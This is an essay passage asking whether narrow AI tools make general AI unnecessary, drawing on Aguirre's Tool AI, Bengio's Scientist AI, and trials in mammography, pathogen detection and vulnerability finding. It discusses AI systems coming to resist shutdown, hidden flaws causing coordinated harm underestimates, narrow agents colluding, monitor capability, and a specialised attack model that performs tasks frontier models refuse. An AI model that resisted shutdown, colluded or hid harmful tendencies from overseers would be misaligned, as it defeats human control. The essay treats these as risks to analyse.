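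## Narrow AI as a less risky alternative

A company that promised to hold back from general AI could still build narrow AI, such as software that reads scans or searches computer code for flaws. Some critics of the race to general AI think narrow AI would provide most of what people want from the technology. As an argument about necessity, their view runs like this:

1. Narrow AI can deliver much of the protection that general AI would.
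2. It adds much less risk.
3. People can have it without building general AI.
4. So general AI fails the necessity test.

The conclusion is an inference from their views, and it follows only with the further premise that general AI's extra protection does not justify its extra risk. An option that provides 90% of the protection can still be worse than one that provides all of it, if the remaining 10% is worth the extra risk.

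### Tool AI and Scientist AI

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, makes a detailed case for the alternative. In the *Executive summary* of *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he defines artificial general intelligence by three properties: autonomy (acting independently), generality (breadth) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He calls controllable systems that don't combine all three at a high level "Tool AI". In the chapter *Engineering the future*, he gives examples that have only one of the properties. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous, a small language model is general, and AlphaGo is intelligent in the sense that it plays the board game Go extremely well. Systems with two of the properties are more useful but riskier.

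Aguirre thinks people would lose "surprisingly little" by stopping there. He argues that physicists need better tools more than they need an artificial physicist. He concedes that cures for disease would take longer, and considers this a real loss.

On this view, a collection of narrow tools should be compared with general AI that people can still control, rather than with a superintelligence it might never match, because abilities that nobody can direct are no benefit. A program such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, can also work without a model of the world that includes itself, so it is unlikely to develop aims such as avoiding shutdown.

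The leading AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, with Cohen and other colleagues, proposes a different kind of system in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would explain the world and answer questions about it without pursuing goals. They think humans could lose control of an AI system only if it combined intelligence, goals and the ability to act, so removing any one of these should prevent most such disasters.

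Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a formal argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous version of this system. It has four main steps:

- The training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X". The system therefore learns to explain what people say and want, instead of imitating them.
- Training moves the system towards the probabilities that the data support. It never rewards the system for what happens after people read a prediction.
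- Before releasing an answer, separate software checks how likely the system thinks the answer is to cause harm, and withholds it if the risk is too high.
- To cause serious harm, the system would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Few of the possible systems would do this, and nothing in the training favours them.

The conclusion depends mostly on the last step, which assumes that training doesn't produce a hidden flaw that could cause many underestimates at once. Suppose a disaster required 20 separate underestimates, each with a one in ten chance. The chance of all 20 would be one in 10²⁰ if they were independent, but it might be as high as one in ten if a single flaw could cause them all. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), from LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, acknowledges that the case rests on assumptions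 and proposes experiments to test them. The argument also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, or agents that people build on top of the system.

Scientist AI would answer questions in any field, and a good enough version would count as general AI, so it is an additional option rather than a kind of narrow AI. An objection to narrow tools may therefore not apply to it. For example, narrow tools might miss connections between virology and economics that Scientist AI would find. Nobody has built the full system, and Bengio and colleagues state what their method of sorting the training data must achieve but don't provide an algorithm for it. But the new, stronger general model that a developer plans to build doesn't exist yet either, so the developer can't dismiss Scientist AI for that reason and should compare the two as projects that might each fail.

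### Reading mammograms

A specialised AI system improved cancer detection in a large Swedish trial of breast screening. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other, software sent the riskier scans to two radiologists and the rest to one, and helped the radiologists spot cancers. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with the software and 73.8% without it, and about 1.5% of women without cancer had a false alarm in both groups. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with the software, but that difference could easily be chance. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the software, Transpara, as a neural network for reading mammograms.

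The trial compared specialised AI with no AI, so it doesn't show whether a general model would have done as well. Other tests suggest that general models were far behind. In *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 correctly judged whether cancer was present in 52.8% of cases from one collection of mammograms. A separate study reported 82.3% accuracy on the same collection for Mammo-CLIP, a model for mammograms. *From Density to Biopsy Decisions and Malignancy Prediction* (2026) tested two later general models. On unmasked images, GPT-5.2 caught 67% of cancers but flagged 38% of benign cases, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 73% and flagged 31%.

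Stronger general models have appeared since, so the gap may have narrowed. Breast cancer is relevant to the claim that advanced AI is needed to reduce mortality, but it is not a catastrophic risk.

### Detecting pandemics and designing vaccines

To catch a pandemic early, health agencies have to notice unfamiliar genetic material or unusual clusters of illness. Specialised systems exist for both. *METAGENE-1* (2025) presents a model with seven billion parameters, trained on more than 1.5 trillion base pairs of DNA and RNA from human wastewater. The model set new records on several genetic benchmarks, including tests of recognising human pathogens. *Artificial Intelligence in Virus Detection* (Liakopoulou and Koutsiaris, 2026) reviews other genome models, such as ViraLM, which can recognise viruses from short fragments of genetic sequence.

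Recognising a pathogen in a benchmark doesn't show that a system can stop an outbreak. *Integrated Deep Learning Surveillance of Unknown Pathogens with Pandemic Potential* describes a model that looks for clusters of unexplained pneumonia in the text of chest-scan reports. In a simulation, its case counts had a correlation of 0.901 with the real ones. But counts that closely match an epidemic can still arrive late, and the researchers have not yet shown that the model's predictions come before cases rise. *Ebola Virus Disease in the Era of One Health and Global Preparedness* notes that nobody has yet shown, during an active outbreak of Ebola or a related virus, that AI forecasts improve health officials' decisions.

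So narrow AI's contribution to pandemic safety is still mostly unproven. But the doubts concern the last steps from AI to reduced risk, and they apply to general AI too. Someone has to collect sewage and act on warnings, whichever system analyses the data. For detection, the evidence favours narrow AI, since specialised models already do much of the recognition and it isn't clear what a general system would add.

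Vaccine design is harder to judge. AlphaFold's predictions can help researchers decide which part of a virus to target, and Aguirre notes that AlphaFold needed only about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4. But choosing a target is an early step, and a general system might also plan experiments, work out why one failed and help run the trials. The useful comparison is between research groups that have only specialised tools and groups that also have a general system. If the groups with the general system had a working vaccine only a few weeks earlier, general AI would have added little protection.

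### Finding software flaws

Researchers have compared specialised and general AI more directly in computer security. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues, 2026) tested six general models and the researchers' own specialised model on 150 pieces of code, about half of them flawed. Each model received a score from 0 to 1 that combined the share of flaws it found with the share of its alarms that were correct. The specialised model scored 0.873, and the best general model, OpenAI's Codex 5.3, scored 0.833.

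That lead is small, and it comes from the specialised model's own developers. It also hides a difference in the kinds of error the two models make. The published rates imply that the specialised model found 66 of 78 flaws and raised seven false alarms, while Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 found 72 and raised 31. An engineer with little time might prefer the specialised model, but someone protecting a power station might accept 24 more false alarms to find six more flaws.

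In a second test, the models had to find 118 known flaws in five web applications without seeing the code. General models found 4–8% of them, or 10–19% with extra security tools. Agents that followed the methods of professional testers detected more than half, although Dahiya and colleagues calculated that figure separately for each type of flaw. The agents could use Claude or Gemini as well as a specialised model, so the result is stronger evidence for good method than for narrow AI.

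The best evidence for a stronger general model comes from Anthropic's restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates finding flaws from writing code that exploits them. It estimates Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, but finds its advantage at discovering them less clear. In May, 21 organisations reported serious flaws at more than three times their 2025 rate. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million of free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with as much effort. In curl, a heavily checked code library that other AI tools had already searched, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

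In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort argues that the system around a model matters more than the model. His company, AISLE, sells such a system. He gave eight small, cheap models the piece of code containing Mythos's best-known discovery, a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, and all eight recognised it. But most of the models he retested on the repaired code still reported a flaw. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* objects that Fort's models had received detailed hints about where to look. Fort partly answers this objection in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, which reports that AISLE's full system found three more flaws in FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished searching it. *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), on the blog of the internet registry APNIC, describes reproducing discoveries like those of Mythos with commercial models and also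 credits the workflow.

Most of these smaller models are also general-purpose, so the results suggest that defenders can find many flaws without the most capable model, but not that narrow AI alone would be enough.

The difference between finding and exploiting flaws matters for necessity. Suppose a program has 100 dangerous flaws. Defenders would repair 80 in time with existing tools, or 90 with a stronger general model. If attackers can exploit a quarter of the flaws that remain, the existing tools leave five exploitable flaws. But if attackers also get the stronger model and can then exploit three quarters of the remaining ten, they can exploit 7.5 on average, so defenders are worse off despite repairing more flaws. In this example, the stronger model helps only if it less than doubles the share of remaining flaws that attackers can exploit.

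Keeping the model away from attackers avoids this problem as long as they have nothing similar. Defenders can also use skill at exploiting flaws to confirm that a suspected flaw is real. An organisation may also want to know whether an intruder could get through its entire network, and a tool that inspects one piece of code at a time cannot determine this. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, found a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. According to Epoch AI, Mythos completed one of these simulations in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it. The evidence therefore favours general models for rehearsing whole attacks, although this is also the ability that defenders have most reason to fear in an attacker.

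### The dangers of narrow AI

The second premise, that narrow AI adds much less risk, is true of some tools but doubtful for others. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* points out that an expert who wants to make a biological weapon needs only a model that is good at biology, though it accepts that losing control of AI is a danger specific to general systems. Choosing narrow AI may therefore avoid most of the danger of losing control but not the danger of misuse.

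Even a tool for detecting disease could do some harm. METAGENE-1 learned to predict the next part of a genetic sequence, so it can also generate sequences. It is unlikely to design a working virus because it learned from short genetic sequences from sewage, but a stronger model trained on complete viral genomes might help someone design one.

In computer security, Dahiya and colleagues made two specialised models from the same base, one for defense and one for attack. The attack model carries out tasks that GPT-5.4 often refuses. They argue that one model can't be optimised for both jobs. If so, specialisation would let a company share the defense model without also handing out the attack model. But anyone who knows how to make the defense model could probably make the attack model too.

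Aguirre asks whether people can manage AI tools and answers "a clear...maybe". He would restrict the public release of powerful ones, because users can strip the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. He also wants developers of autonomous systems to state the probability of failure and justify the figure, as engineers do in other safety-critical fields. Bengio and colleagues add that narrow agents might collude, and suggest limiting what each can do, so that a system for driving cars can only drive.

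The argument against general AI can still hold if the second premise is somewhat too optimistic. In the earlier four-option example, when added risk counted double, narrow AI remained the best choice as long as it added less than 1.5 points of risk, three times the original figure. A government can also choose which uses of narrow AI to support, for example by funding pathogen detectors but not virus design.

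### Whether narrow AI depends on general AI

Some specialised systems are built without general models. METAGENE-1, for example, was trained on genetic sequences. But Dahiya and colleagues started from a general open model with 80 billion parameters, and AISLE's system uses general models from several companies. Aguirre mentions that companies often "distil" small specialised models from larger ones by training them on the larger models' outputs. Some apparently narrow tasks, such as driving a car, also require broad knowledge, because almost anything might appear on a road.

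This doesn't refute the third premise, because a general-purpose model can fall well short of general AI. Anyone can already download the kind of model that Dahiya and colleagues used, and specialising it doesn't require building a stronger one. The premise would fail if each new generation of narrow tools needed a more powerful general model to learn from. Choosing narrow AI would then mean building those models too, so the comparison would have to include their risks.

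Users might also turn narrow tools into something general. In a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler argued that a large set of AI services could together reach superintelligent abilities without any single all-purpose agent. This supports the first premise by suggesting that tools could eventually do nearly everything. But Drexler also expected self-modifying agents to become easier to build in such a world, even as the reasons for building them weakened, so somebody might build one anyway.

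Scientist AI has the same weakness. As Bengio and colleagues explain, a user could repeatedly ask it what an agent would do to achieve some goal, and have other software carry out the answers. They would use a second copy of the system to block dangerous requests, but say that technical measures are not enough without laws and treaties. Aguirre admits that his three properties are hard to separate, because increasing one a lot tends to increase the others. His proposal therefore includes legal limits on the computing power that companies may use to train and run AI. Without a rule like this, a policy of building only narrow AI might still lead to general AI, only more slowly. The delay could still be worthwhile if people used it for safety research.

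### Extra protection and extra risk

Narrow AI can make general AI unnecessary even if it protects people less well, because only general AI's extra protection can justify its extra risk. Supporters of general AI therefore can't cite the prevention of a pandemic that sewage monitoring would have stopped anyway, but critics still have to weigh the deaths that narrow tools would fail to prevent.

There are most such people in the mortality version. Aguirre argues that waiting does little harm, because people can build general AI once it is safe and "almost everyone" will still benefit. But at Bostrom's figure for daily deaths, 62 million people die each year. In the four-option example, general AI after a delay added 2.5 percentage points more risk than narrow AI. In a world of eight billion people, that is 200 million expected deaths, or about 3.2 years of deaths at the current rate. If general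 AI would end nearly all current deaths more than 3.2 years earlier than researchers with narrow tools could, it would save more people now alive than the added risk would be expected to kill, even without counting other catastrophes it might prevent. If added risk counts double, the lead would have to exceed 6.4 years.

This is probably the strongest case for general AI. Ageing involves many kinds of disease at once, and general AI could plausibly deliver such cures several years before narrow AI, if it can deliver them at all. But it is very uncertain whether it can, and the calculation, like Bostrom's models, leaves out future generations. The Swedish trial is evidence that narrow tools can already help with one common disease, but it isn't evidence that they could cure most diseases.

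Narrow AI may also be inadequate against dangerous AI built by rivals. Bengio and colleagues hold that a system that checks an AI agent's actions must be at least as capable as the agent. If they are right, a narrow tool can't reliably supervise a general agent. Agreements and controls on computer chips might stop rivals from building one, but if those fail, defenders may need some kind of general AI, though not necessarily another agent. Checking agents is one of the main uses Bengio and colleagues propose for Scientist AI, but it would have to be ready in time. As a stopgap, they propose adapting an existing frontier model to do the checking, which would be quicker but offer weaker assurance of safety.
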